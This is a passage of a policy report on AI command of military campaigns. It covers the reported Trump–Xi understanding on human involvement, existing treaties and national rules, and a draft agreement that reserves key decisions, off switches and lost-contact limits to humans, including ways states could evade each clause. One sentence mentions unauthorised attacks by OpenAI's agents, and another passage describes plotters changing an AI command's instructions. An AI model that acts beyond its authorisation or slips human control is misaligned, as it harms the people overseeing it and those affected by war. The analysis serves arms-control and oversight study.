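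Lim doubts that this would work. Decision-support software depends on reports about readiness, supplies and personnel, and officers who have seen their superiors disappear have good reason to exaggerate. The Central Military Commission knows that units do this, and at the end of 2025 it issued rules against "false war-preparedness" and fabricated training results. PLA Daily often discusses bad data and false reporting, but Lim found no article that linked the purges to the quality of data for military AI. The danger is smaller for systems that rely on sensors, such as those that track submarines. It would be greater with the flattering AI models that, Liu reported, the newspaper warned about in June, because Xi would then receive flattering output based on exaggerated reports.

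The argument about bad data is convincing, but the claim about Xi's motives is less certain. Lim says only that AI "may" be Xi's wager. The procurement requests that bear on command are for decision support, which could leave human commanders in place. Lim also mentions another explanation for the empty posts, that Xi now directs operations himself, with his personal staff. In that case, the purges are concentrating command in Xi rather than transferring it to AI.

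### Commanding without officers' consent

Apart from its speed, AI command could appeal to a ruler who wants to fight a hopeless war or fire on crowds at home, because some human officers may refuse to pass on such orders. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, and other officers took the troops in. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister joined a coup in Moscow that collapsed within three days, partly because commanders would not storm the Russian parliament building.

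Rulers normally have to give officers something in return for obedience. In *PLA Watch #17*, Saunders describes a tacit bargain that many scholars see in China, in which the party allows the PLA some autonomy in military matters in exchange for political loyalty. Small Wars Journal's *Why Xi’s Search for Loyalty is Strangling the PLA’s Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that Xi now puts loyalty ahead of the autonomy that commanders need on a modern battlefield. If a ruler had an AI that could run the campaign and reliably obeyed him, he would no longer have to choose between loyalty and competence, and he wouldn't need anyone's consent.

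Such a ruler would prefer AI command even if his rival adopted it too, so he isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. The threat that the rival would follow would not deter him. An elected leader might feel the same temptation, but legislatures and courts have good reason to resist it. American officers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and Congress would give up that safeguard if it let software replace them.

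An AI command would also expose the ruler to a new kind of coup. Plotters who want to use an army have to win over many officers, any of whom might give them away, but to use an AI command they might need only the few people who can change its instructions. Xi has reason to worry about those people too, since investigators have pursued executives at the state companies that make China's weapons. A ruler who fears a coup may well feel safer with several generals who distrust one another than with one system that commands all his forces.

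## What have states already agreed?

On 19 November 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. This is the closest rival powers have come to an agreement on human command, but almost everything the public knows about it comes from one television interview.

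### The Shenzhen understanding

Bessent told CNBC that people should always be "involved in any military decisions" made by SI, and he ruled out letting it be "autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Later in the interview, he described the agreement between Trump and Xi as ruling out the launch of any "major military operation" without human involvement.

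These are three different rules. The first covers every military decision, however small, but requires only that a human be involved, so a commander who gave each sortie six seconds of attention would satisfy it. The second covers only major actions but seems stricter about them, and it implies that AI may act alone in minor ones. The third covers only the launch of an operation, so it would let an AI command an entire campaign once a president had ordered it. Bessent was speaking in an interview and probably didn't mean to choose among these rules, but anyone drafting an agreement would have to.

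In the Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on the state news agency Xinhua. "Control" is a stronger word than "involved", but the sentence doesn't mention armed forces or decisions, and it reports what Xi said rather than what the two men agreed. Xi had already called for AI to stay "always under human control" at the White House in September, as the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) reported.

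Even the English translations vary between "security risks" (Xinhua, quoted in Rediff, 2026) and "safety risks" (Global Times), presumably because the Chinese word *anquan* means both. An agreement would need Chinese and English texts that the two governments had checked against each other.

No such text is public. VOA reported the following week that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. As of 20 November, the White House had not published its own account of the meeting, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The White House also didn't answer a request for comment on the understanding, Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent*.

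China's silence about military decisions is only weak evidence that Xi didn't agree to Bessent's version. Beijing's summary also left out the trade truce, rare earths and chip controls, and it didn't name Iran, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Trump said he and Xi had discussed trade and oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, so the summary evidently omits a good deal of what they discussed. Xi may well have agreed with a general remark that humans should stay in charge, since he had nothing to lose by agreeing.

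A spoken promise can bind a state. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister, Nils Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat that his government would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland, and in 1933 an international court held Norway to it. But Ihlen gave a clear answer to a specific request and recorded it in his own minute. An American minister's summary of a conversation between two other people is much weaker evidence.

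Not much has followed so far. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", but didn't say what they would cover or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Trump was describing something still to be done, whereas Bessent described something already agreed. Eight days later neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which would be an obvious occasion to put the understanding in writing.

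Bessent also said that the understanding has "nothing to do with competition", in which he thinks the United States must stay ahead. If he is right that the two are separate, neither side would gain much by cheating, and the promise would be fairly easy to keep. But Bessent runs the Treasury, and the Pentagon, whose AI strategy says that speed wins, would have to turn his words into orders for commanders.

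### What counts as "major"?

Neither government has defined a "major" military action. Defining it by size would give a very different result from defining it by consequences, as the blockade case shows.

If size is the test, tomorrow's air plan is major because it involves about 400 sorties, and a single strike on the mobile launcher is minor. An AI could then order that strike alone, even though it would hit the territory of a nuclear power. If consequences are the test, the strike is major and most of the air plan isn't. Testing by consequences fits the purpose of the understanding much better, but it is harder because someone has to predict the consequences first, perhaps in ten minutes.

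The definition of a single action also matters. If the whole campaign counts as one action that the government approved at the start, nothing the AI does afterwards needs human approval. If each strike counts separately, an AI could carry out hundreds of minor actions that together widen the war.

Governments tend to interpret words like "major" in their own favour. Under the US War Powers Resolution, a president who sends forces into "hostilities" must generally withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves. In 2011, when American aircraft were still bombing Libya after that deadline, the Obama administration argued that the operation didn't amount to hostilities. A government that wanted its AI to act alone could just as easily argue that a strike wasn't major.

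Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless certain decisions are clearly reserved for humans. He also said there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, widen or prolong a war. Without such scenarios, officials will struggle to agree on which decisions to reserve.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

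China and the United States already had a clearer agreement on a narrower subject. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The official Chinese summary contained a similar statement. The Shenzhen understanding has no matching written record of this kind.

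The statement covers one decision, but what leads up to it can matter as much. Suppose an AI interprets the silent radar and the flash on the coast as the start of a nuclear attack, and a president orders retaliation as a result. He made the decision himself, but nearly everything he knew about the attack came from the AI. The United States, Britain and France promised more in 2022, when they said they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to *informing* a decision on nuclear use, as well as to carrying it out.

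The statement also does not cover conventional attacks on nuclear forces. In the blockade case, some of the mainland launchers may carry nuclear missiles. An AI that ordered a conventional strike on them would not have used a nuclear weapon, but the strike might provoke the other side into using one.

Biden and Xi also called for a "prudent and responsible" approach to military AI in general. That commitment covers campaign command, but it would be hard to say what would violate it.

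Russia was not part of the Lima statement. It did join China and the United States in a Declaration Toward Peace in Shenzhen, in which the three leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to hold talks on nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The reported passages don't mention AI. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution about the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems, but neither the United States nor Russia supported it.

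### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Under Trump, they discussed AI again at a summit in May 2026, and officials then planned his administration's first AI dialogue for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

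Trump did not sound eager when he posted on 24 September, the day of his White House meeting with Xi, that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". But Bessent had already met his Chinese counterpart that week, and said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of problems. When the summit ended, both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump told reporters the same day that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

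The channel seems to be mainly for warnings about AI models that do something dangerous, which could include unauthorised attacks like the one OpenAI's agents carried out in July. Public statements don't say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's value would depend on those details and on how much priority each government gave it. An alert that reaches a finance ministry hours later won't help a commander who has just lost radar.

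In September the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, which may be more useful to her. A modest precedent at theatre level is the September 2024 video call between Admiral Samuel Paparo of US Indo-Pacific Command and General Wu Yanan, who headed the PLA's Southern Theatre Command. On a call like that, one theatre commander could ask another whether his forces had just attacked a radar. The call would help less if an AI had ordered the attack and the other commander didn't yet know.

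The dialogue may eventually address command more directly. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But he was talking about AI in general, and exchanging practices doesn't oblige either side to adopt them.

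### Declarations on military AI

Larger groups of states have signed declarations about military AI that are not legally binding. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. By the end of 2024, nearly 60 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not.

The declaration is relevant to campaign command because the State Department's explanation of it counts decision-support systems, as well as weapons, as military AI. States that endorse it pledge to have senior officials oversee "high-consequence" uses, to train people to understand a system's limits and be less prone to automation bias, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. But the declaration doesn't reserve any decision for a human, so a government could put an AI in command of a campaign, have a minister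 oversee the project, and reasonably claim to be keeping all these promises.

The first version contained one such rule, that humans should stay in control of decisions on nuclear use, but the version that other states endorsed in November 2023 left it out.

A separate series of summits, called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), has lost the support of the United States and China. Both countries backed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the final document but China didn't. Neither endorsed the document from the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it, among them Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. It affirms human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourages clear chains of command. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister,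 said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma over such limits.

The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea voting against. The resolution affirms that international law applies to military AI, and it asked the secretary-general to collect states' views with a focus on uses other than autonomous weapons. This gave governments a forum to discuss AI in headquarters. But General Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations, so this one could produce at most a report and further talks.

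### Two more years in Geneva

The longest-running talks are about lethal autonomous weapons, which states have discussed since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision.

States held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. It ended with a mandate for a group of government experts to draw up an instrument within two years. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or something weaker, according to Anews.

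Most of the governments that took a position wanted more. Nearly 100 had called for negotiations on a legally binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, and the United States was among those that refused (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). In October, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

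Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. But the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and campaigners at Stop Killer Robots described the result as the lowest common denominator.

The new mandate is a small step forward. Under the 2023 mandate, the experts were to formulate "elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature. They may now write the instrument itself, but its nature is still undecided, and because decisions require consensus, the United States or Russia can still block the result.

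Even a strong treaty from Geneva would probably cover little of campaign command. The experts' draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify or select a target and engage it without a human operator intervening. Planning software with no weapon attached doesn't fit this description. If an AI headquarters sent its orders straight to uncrewed launchers, lawyers could argue that the software and launchers together formed one weapon system. The argument would be much weaker if the orders went to a human crew, because a person would then fire each missile.

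### National rules

The best-known national rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field, though systems that defend a base or a ship under human supervision are exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

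The directive is about weapon systems, so it doesn't cover a program that only drafts or orders a campaign. The Pentagon can also change it without anyone else's approval, though a law of December 2023 requires it to inform Congress of any change within 30 days.

Congress has gone furthest on nuclear weapons. The defence act for 2025 states as US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. For the rest of the armed forces, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced two bills in June 2026, the Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act and the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act. According to Frudd, they aim to preserve human judgement and accountability and protect the skills of people who work with AI. Neither has passed, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January.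 Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, so Kelly could reintroduce them with better prospects, though Trump could veto them.

China has said since 2018 that it favours a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It defines these weapons narrowly. In a 2022 paper it listed the features of an "unacceptable" weapon, which include having no human control at any point and being impossible to stop once started, so a weapon with an off switch would arguably be acceptable. The closest thing to a Chinese rule on command is a ban on AI leading the armed forces, which the South China Morning Post described in its report on the virtual commander. If that rule is in force, China has set itself a stricter limit than any it has agreed with another state. But outsiders can't read the rule, and the Central Military Commission could presumably change it in secret.

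Britain's 2022 policy promises "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons and says the country does not intend to develop fully autonomous ones. It also guarantees human political control of British nuclear weapons, however the armed forces use AI. Like the Pentagon's "appropriate levels", "context-appropriate" lets the Ministry of Defence decide how much involvement a headquarters needs.

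### The suppliers' limits

For a few months the firmest limits on the American armed forces' use of AI came from a company's terms. Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon on condition that nobody used it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, which would have removed both conditions.

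Each side had a reasonable argument. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons, not that such weapons were always wrong. The Pentagon replied that a private company shouldn't decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Many people who want strict limits on military AI might agree, since a company can change its terms as freely as a ministry can change a directive, and voters can't remove its chief executive.

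Anthropic refused to give way. At the end of February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label normally meant for firms that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California blocked the measures while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order. The courts couldn't make the Pentagon choose Anthropic's products. A limit set by one supplier has little effect if another will work without it, and xAI's Grok Gov Model was soon in use in Maven.

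OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It says its models may not direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, or take over other high-stakes decisions where those rules require human approval. The second limit is one of the few written anywhere that could apply to campaign decisions. But it adds nothing to the rules it refers to, and the main one, Directive 3000.09, is about weapons. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the rules as they stood when the two sides signed, so a later policy change wouldn't loosen it.

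Anthropic's conditions had a similar gap. They would have stopped Claude from choosing and attacking targets without a human, but not from drafting a whole campaign for an officer to sign.

### Which decisions do these texts cover?

| Text | Decisions it covers | Campaign command? | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | "Any military decisions", or only "major" actions | Yes, if "major" includes it | Spoken; known from the American side |
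| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No, beyond a call for prudence | Political; both governments recorded it |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Development and use of military AI | Partly: senior oversight of high-consequence uses | Not binding; China and Russia outside |
| REAIM summit document, 2026 | Human responsibility for AI-powered weapons | Indirectly, through clear chains of command | Not binding; the US and China outside |
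| UN resolution, 2024 | Military AI other than autonomous weapons | Only as a subject for discussion | Recommendation |
| CCW mandate, 2026 | Lethal autonomous weapons | Probably not | Two years to draft; legal force undecided |
| US–China incident channel, 2026 | Warnings about serious AI incidents | Not mentioned | Agreed; details unpublished |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Weapon systems with autonomous functions | No | Binds the Pentagon, which can change it |
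| US defence act for 2025 | Carrying out a president's nuclear decisions | No | Statement of policy in law |
| British policy, 2022 | Autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons | Only through general human involvement | National policy |
| OpenAI's contract, 2026 | Autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions | Only where Pentagon rules already require a human | Contract |

Governments have paid most attention to the lowest and highest levels of command, where a weapon is fired or a president considers nuclear war. Each involves a single decision, so it is fairly easy to say that a human must make it. Commanding a campaign involves many people and weeks of planning, and armed forces keep nearly all of it secret. Activists have also found it easier to interest the public in killer robots than in who plans air operations.

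The gap is large. Suppose the relief force in the blockade case replaced its theatre commander with an AI. The AI plans the strikes, chooses the targets and sends the orders, and human crews on ships and aircraft carry them out. No weapon fires without a person, so Directive 3000.09 and the draft from Geneva barely cover this arrangement. Nobody uses a nuclear weapon, so the Biden–Xi statement doesn't apply either.

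The law of war would still apply. Some lawyers would conclude that it already requires a human in command, because it places duties on commanders that an AI can't legally hold. But no treaty explicitly requires one, and a government could answer that the crews and ministers share those duties.

Only the Shenzhen understanding might forbid the arrangement, depending on which of Bessent's sentences one takes as the rule. The first would require humans to be involved in each of the AI's decisions, and it isn't clear whether a crew that merely obeys an order counts as involved. The third would allow the arrangement, because a human government launched the operation.

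## What would an agreement have to say?

Bessent told CNBC that neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times. Both governments could easily accept that wording because it would require almost no change in how their headquarters work.

### Three headquarters

Suppose three generals each command a theatre headquarters that uses AI, and each headquarters launches a major offensive.

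- General Ames wrote the intent himself, set the criteria and sat through the wargames. He threw out two of the AI's options and asked for another. On the fourth day he chose among plans he had helped to shape.
- General Boyle received a finished plan with a recommendation attached, and signed it a minute later.
- General Cole set some limits last Tuesday and switched the system on. It has issued orders ever since, and he heard about this morning's offensive at breakfast.

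A human was involved in all three offensives. Arguably, a human even launched all three, since Cole's system would have done nothing if he had left it off. Other wordings are better, but most would still permit at least one of the weaker cases.

| Rule | Ames | Boyle | Cole |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human is involved | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| A human can stop the system | Complies | Complies | Complies |
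| A human approves every order | Complies | Complies | Breaks it |
| No AI gives orders to soldiers | Complies | Complies | Breaks it, unless his forces are uncrewed |
| A human makes certain decisions, with time and information to refuse | Complies | Breaks it if the plan contains such a decision | Breaks it if the system makes such a decision itself |

Boyle's case is plausible. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, the Chinese security scholar Sun Chenghao writes in reply to Sisson that many systems with a human nominally in or on the loop reduce that person's role to formal approval or symbolic oversight. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, gives the example of American Patriot missile batteries shooting down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Humans were in the loop both times, but the automation had left them with a poor understanding of what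 the system was doing.

Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* that by the time an AI requests approval for a specific strike, it is far too late. This helps explain why Ames has more control than Boyle. But an early choice isn't enough by itself. Cole also chose early, but he never considered the offensive his system eventually launched.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues would ban "AI generals", meaning any AI system that issues battlefield commands to human soldiers. This short rule would stop Cole if his ships and aircraft have crews, but not if they are drones. It would not apply to Boyle, because her orders go out under her own name.

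### A draft in five clauses

The last rule in the table is the most promising, but it is also the hardest to write. Two rivals who wanted it might agree on something like this:

1. Only a human may decide to open hostilities, to strike a kind of target or an area that no human has yet approved in this conflict, to attack the other side's nuclear command or early-warning systems (including by cyber-attack), or to give an AI system more authority. Each approval lapses after 72 hours. Machines may still shoot down incoming weapons.
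2. Each side names the post that makes each of these decisions.
3. The holder of that post has at least an hour for each decision. He or she sees how old the evidence is, how the other side may respond, and at least one alternative that the AI did not write.
4. Whenever an AI can issue orders, a human who can stop it is on duty.
5. An AI that loses contact with that human may defend its forces but may not start new attacks.

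The hour and the 72 hours are only illustrations, and negotiators would argue about both.

### Opening a war and widening it

Reserving the decision to open hostilities for humans would constrain a military very little, since hardly any government wants software to start its wars. A state would most likely evade the rule by calling an attack self-defence. A destroyer has to shoot down an incoming missile within seconds, so the draft lets machines do that. Firing at the launcher afterwards is a separate act, and the draft requires a human to decide on it if nobody has yet approved such targets. A state could also begin with jamming or cyber-attacks and deny that these were hostilities, so the parties would have to specify which of these count.

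The rule on new targets and new areas would be a greater military disadvantage. In the blockade case, it would probably mean letting the mobile launcher escape. But once a human has approved mainland launchers as a kind of target, the commander's forces can strike the next one as soon as they find it. She also benefits, because the rule would bar the rival's AI from extending the war to her bases at home within seconds. The rule would barely affect strikes on the fixed missile sites, since she has a day or two to consider them.

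The agreement would have to define "area" by map coordinates. China regards Taiwan as its own territory, so it could otherwise say that a strike there did not attack another country's territory. Coordinates would let the two sides apply the rule without settling who owns the island.

The 72-hour limit on approvals is meant to stop a headquarters from evading this rule by approving everything on the first day, in categories as broad as "military infrastructure". At an hour per decision, an officer who worked twelve hours a day and did nothing else could keep at most 36 approvals in force. A real commander could manage far fewer and would have to choose which kinds of target mattered. The draft would still need to limit how broad each approval may be, because otherwise one approval could cover half a country.

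The rule on wider authority stops Cole from complying by simply giving his system more freedom. Following it would take little effort in peacetime but would be a nuisance in a war, when engineers may want to update software every night. It would also be easy to break without anyone noticing, because an engineer could lower the confidence level at which the system acts without anyone issuing an order. The clause would therefore have to cover changes to settings as well as formal instructions.

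### What counts as nuclear command?

The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes the American nuclear command and control network as including facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people. The network relies on systems on the ground, in the air, at sea, in space and in cyberspace. A conventional campaign against a nuclear power could unintentionally hit parts of such a network. Sun notes that many missiles, bombers and satellite channels serve both nuclear and conventional missions, and that separating the two is often technically infeasible.

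The simplest answer would be for each side to give the other a list of the systems it wants the rule to cover. The list would show a rival which systems matter most, so a state could leave off its most secret sites and accept the risk that the rival's AI would strike them without human approval. A state might also pad the list with ordinary radars to protect them, but it would gain little, since the rule would only require a human to spend an hour deciding whether to strike.

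For the attacker, the disadvantage would come mostly at the start of a war, when air forces usually try to blind the other side's radars. An hour for each such decision could easily fit into a planned opening strike, but not into an unplanned reply.

### The person, the hour and the off switch

Naming a human for each decision would not be entirely new to either country. Under China's "Chairman Responsibility System", only the chairman of the Central Military Commission may order the launch of nuclear weapons, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. Campaign decisions are harder to assign, because in the PLA the right person to name might be the commander or the political commissar. The agreement should name posts rather than individuals, with successors for each, because officers die in wars and Xi has left many senior posts empty.

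Naming an officer under this clause would let an enemy know whom to kill or cut off to paralyse a headquarters, though the order of succession could stay secret. A government could evade the clause by naming a junior officer who approves everything. Setting a minimum rank would help, but letting the named officer refuse without asking anyone's permission would help more.

The clause on time and information is meant to address Boyle's case. If the Minab strike had needed a reserved decision, the clause would also have required someone to see that the record of the school was years old. Boyle could easily fake the hour by signing after a minute and leaving the order on her desk for the other fifty-nine, and the staff could write an alternative so bad that nobody would choose it. An agreement can't make anyone think a decision through, but a headquarters that wanted to take the clause seriously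 could plant errors to test its commander's reviews.

An off switch also creates a risk, because aircraft already in the air need tankers and might be lost if the system stopped completely. "Stop" should therefore mean no new attacks, while refuelling, rescue and air defence continue. A country could evade the requirement by ordering the person at the switch never to use it. The two sides could require each headquarters to use its switch during exercises, which would at least show that the switch worked.

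The rule for lost communications would hurt armed forces most in a war, because an enemy could stop an attack by jamming the link between the AI and its human supervisor. Armed forces could reduce the damage by passing supervision to a human nearer the front, as they already pass on command when a headquarters goes silent. They will still be tempted to let the AI carry on alone. But if losing contact gave an AI more freedom, a commander could evade the other clauses by deliberately cutting the link.

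### What Sisson and Jiang propose

Sisson, of Brookings, and Jiang, of Fudan University, proposed parts of such an agreement in *Advancing human control of military AI*, which Brookings published in September 2026. Both take part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019.

According to The Straits Times, Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to initiate AI-enabled cyber-attacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications, or on its strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants red lines that stop AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously. He also wants protections for energy, finance and healthcare, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents.

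The two agree on most of the substance. Sisson's proposal is mainly about who starts an attack, whereas Jiang also wants common definitions, protection for named civilian sectors and a way to talk once something has gone wrong. Their wording also differs, which matters for the three generals. Cole could say that he "initiated" a cyber-attack by switching an agent on last week, and Boyle could say that hers was not "autonomous" because she signed for it. Both proposals therefore need something like the clause on time and information.

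Neither proposal, as reported, would forbid a human from ordering an AI-enabled attack on nuclear command. In his reply to Sisson, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief who also belongs to the dialogue, suggests that both countries pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command at all. This would be safer and much simpler to apply, since nobody would have to ask who gave the order, but each side would give up an option it may want in a war.

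Jiang wants a shared definition because the two countries could otherwise use identical words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. The dialogue's experience suggests that agreeing on one will be difficult. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) explains that the American and Chinese teams wrote parallel glossaries of AI terms so that each side would know what the other meant. Agreeing on cases may be easier. Each government could say whether Ames, Boyle and Cole comply, and any difference between the governments' answers would show where they disagree.

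Jiang's hotline would let one government tell the other that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The existing military line has a poor reputation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until its leaders have decided how to respond, which may take days.

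A better telephone wouldn't fix that, but the leaders could settle a few responses in advance. A duty officer could have standing permission to send Jiang's three messages and nothing else. "Under investigation" commits a government to very little, and it might be enough to stop the other side from firing back within ten minutes. A state could abuse the line by attacking on purpose and then claiming an accident. To discourage this, the agreement could require any state that claims an accident to shut down the responsible system for a day or two.

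### If AI did command

If both governments had already handed control of their campaigns to AI, they would need rules for how their systems acted toward each other, because a list of decisions reserved for generals would not help much.

An agreement could give both countries' AI systems the same list of targets they may not attack, and require each system to respond to an attack with slightly less force than it received. Engineers from both countries would then need to agree on how to measure force, including whether jamming a radar is milder than sinking a patrol boat, and by how much. Each country would also have to trust that the other had not changed these limits in its software, which an engineer could do in an afternoon.

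An agreement could require pauses. The Belfer Center at Harvard describes automated warning systems that can pause engagements when they detect risk factors. In the earlier example of two AIs that overreact to each other, the moves became 38 times as strong after ten rounds. If both systems had to hold fire for an hour after every third round, the moves would be only about three times as strong when the governments first had time to look. But one side could save its strongest attack for just before a pause. The other would then have to wait an hour to respond, which few governments would accept.

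Each side could agree to tell the other in advance what its systems will do without human approval, for example that they will fire on any drone within 20 miles of a carrier. This would prevent some accidents, but it would also let the rival know that its drones can safely fly 21 miles away.

The agreement would have to let either government send a signal that stops both systems. A side that was losing would want to send it constantly, so the agreement might allow each side two halts a week. Forgery is a bigger danger. Kahl worries about synthetic voices and messages on the channels the two countries already have, and he proposes agreed ways to verify text and speech. A hacker would have much to gain from a signal that could freeze an enemy's whole army. It would be safer to send the signal to a human on each side who then pressed a switch, but neither side would then have full AI command.

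Rules for two AI commanders are harder to agree on than a rule that keeps humans in command. A state can keep a human-command rule by controlling its own officers, without knowing anything about the rival's software. Rules for AI commanders have to work when the two systems interact, and the only convincing test would be to run them against each other. Neither side would want to do that, because it would reveal how each planned to fight.

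Pauses and notice do have two advantages. They sacrifice less speed, so a state gains less by cheating. It is also easier to see whether the other side has stopped firing than whether one of its generals really read a plan. They would also be useful alongside the five clauses, because those clauses leave most of a campaign to whatever AI each side chooses to use.

### Statement, declaration, code or treaty

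The same clauses could appear in documents of very different kinds. The times in the table are rough guesses.

| Form | What it could contain | Time to agree | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel statements | A sentence or two from each leader | Weeks | Each side may mean something different |
| Political declaration | One text, with the list of reserved decisions | Months | Either side can drop it without breaking the law |
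| Military-to-military code | Definitions, example cases, hotline messages | A year or two | It can't bind the politicians who make the largest decisions |
| Treaty | All five clauses | Many years | It needs two-thirds of the US Senate and is slow to amend |

Some specialists want none of these for now. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the two governments should limit their talks to a modest exchange of technical best practices and avoid an arms-control-style deal. Such talks are easy to start and hard to disrupt, but a commander whose radar has gone silent would not learn from them whether the other side's AI is allowed to attack on its own.

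Simmons-Edler and colleagues prefer a standing international forum to a fixed treaty, because AI changes too quickly for fixed rules. They have in mind standards for testing military AI, which governments would apply with their own staff and without revealing sensitive details. Their reasoning is sound for tests but applies much less to reserved decisions. Bombing the mainland will mean the same thing in ten years, whatever software recommends it. The list of reserved decisions could therefore go into a lasting text, while a forum kept the technical standards up to date.

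A written declaration followed by a military code looks like the most practical combination. The presidents could put the list into a single text, in English and Chinese, when they meet in Miami. Officers could then work out the details, as they did in 2014 for encounters between ships. Much of what Kahl proposes would suit a code. He suggests advance notice of exercises that involve AI, a standard procedure for when an AI-enabled system does something unintended, and a pledge that only a human may authorise weapons fire in routine peacetime encounters. Both sides would give up almost nothing by making this pledge, since neither wants a patrol to end in gunfire.

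Finding negotiators may take time. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, The Straits Times reports, but in Washington responsibility for it is divided among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies.

### Who has to join?

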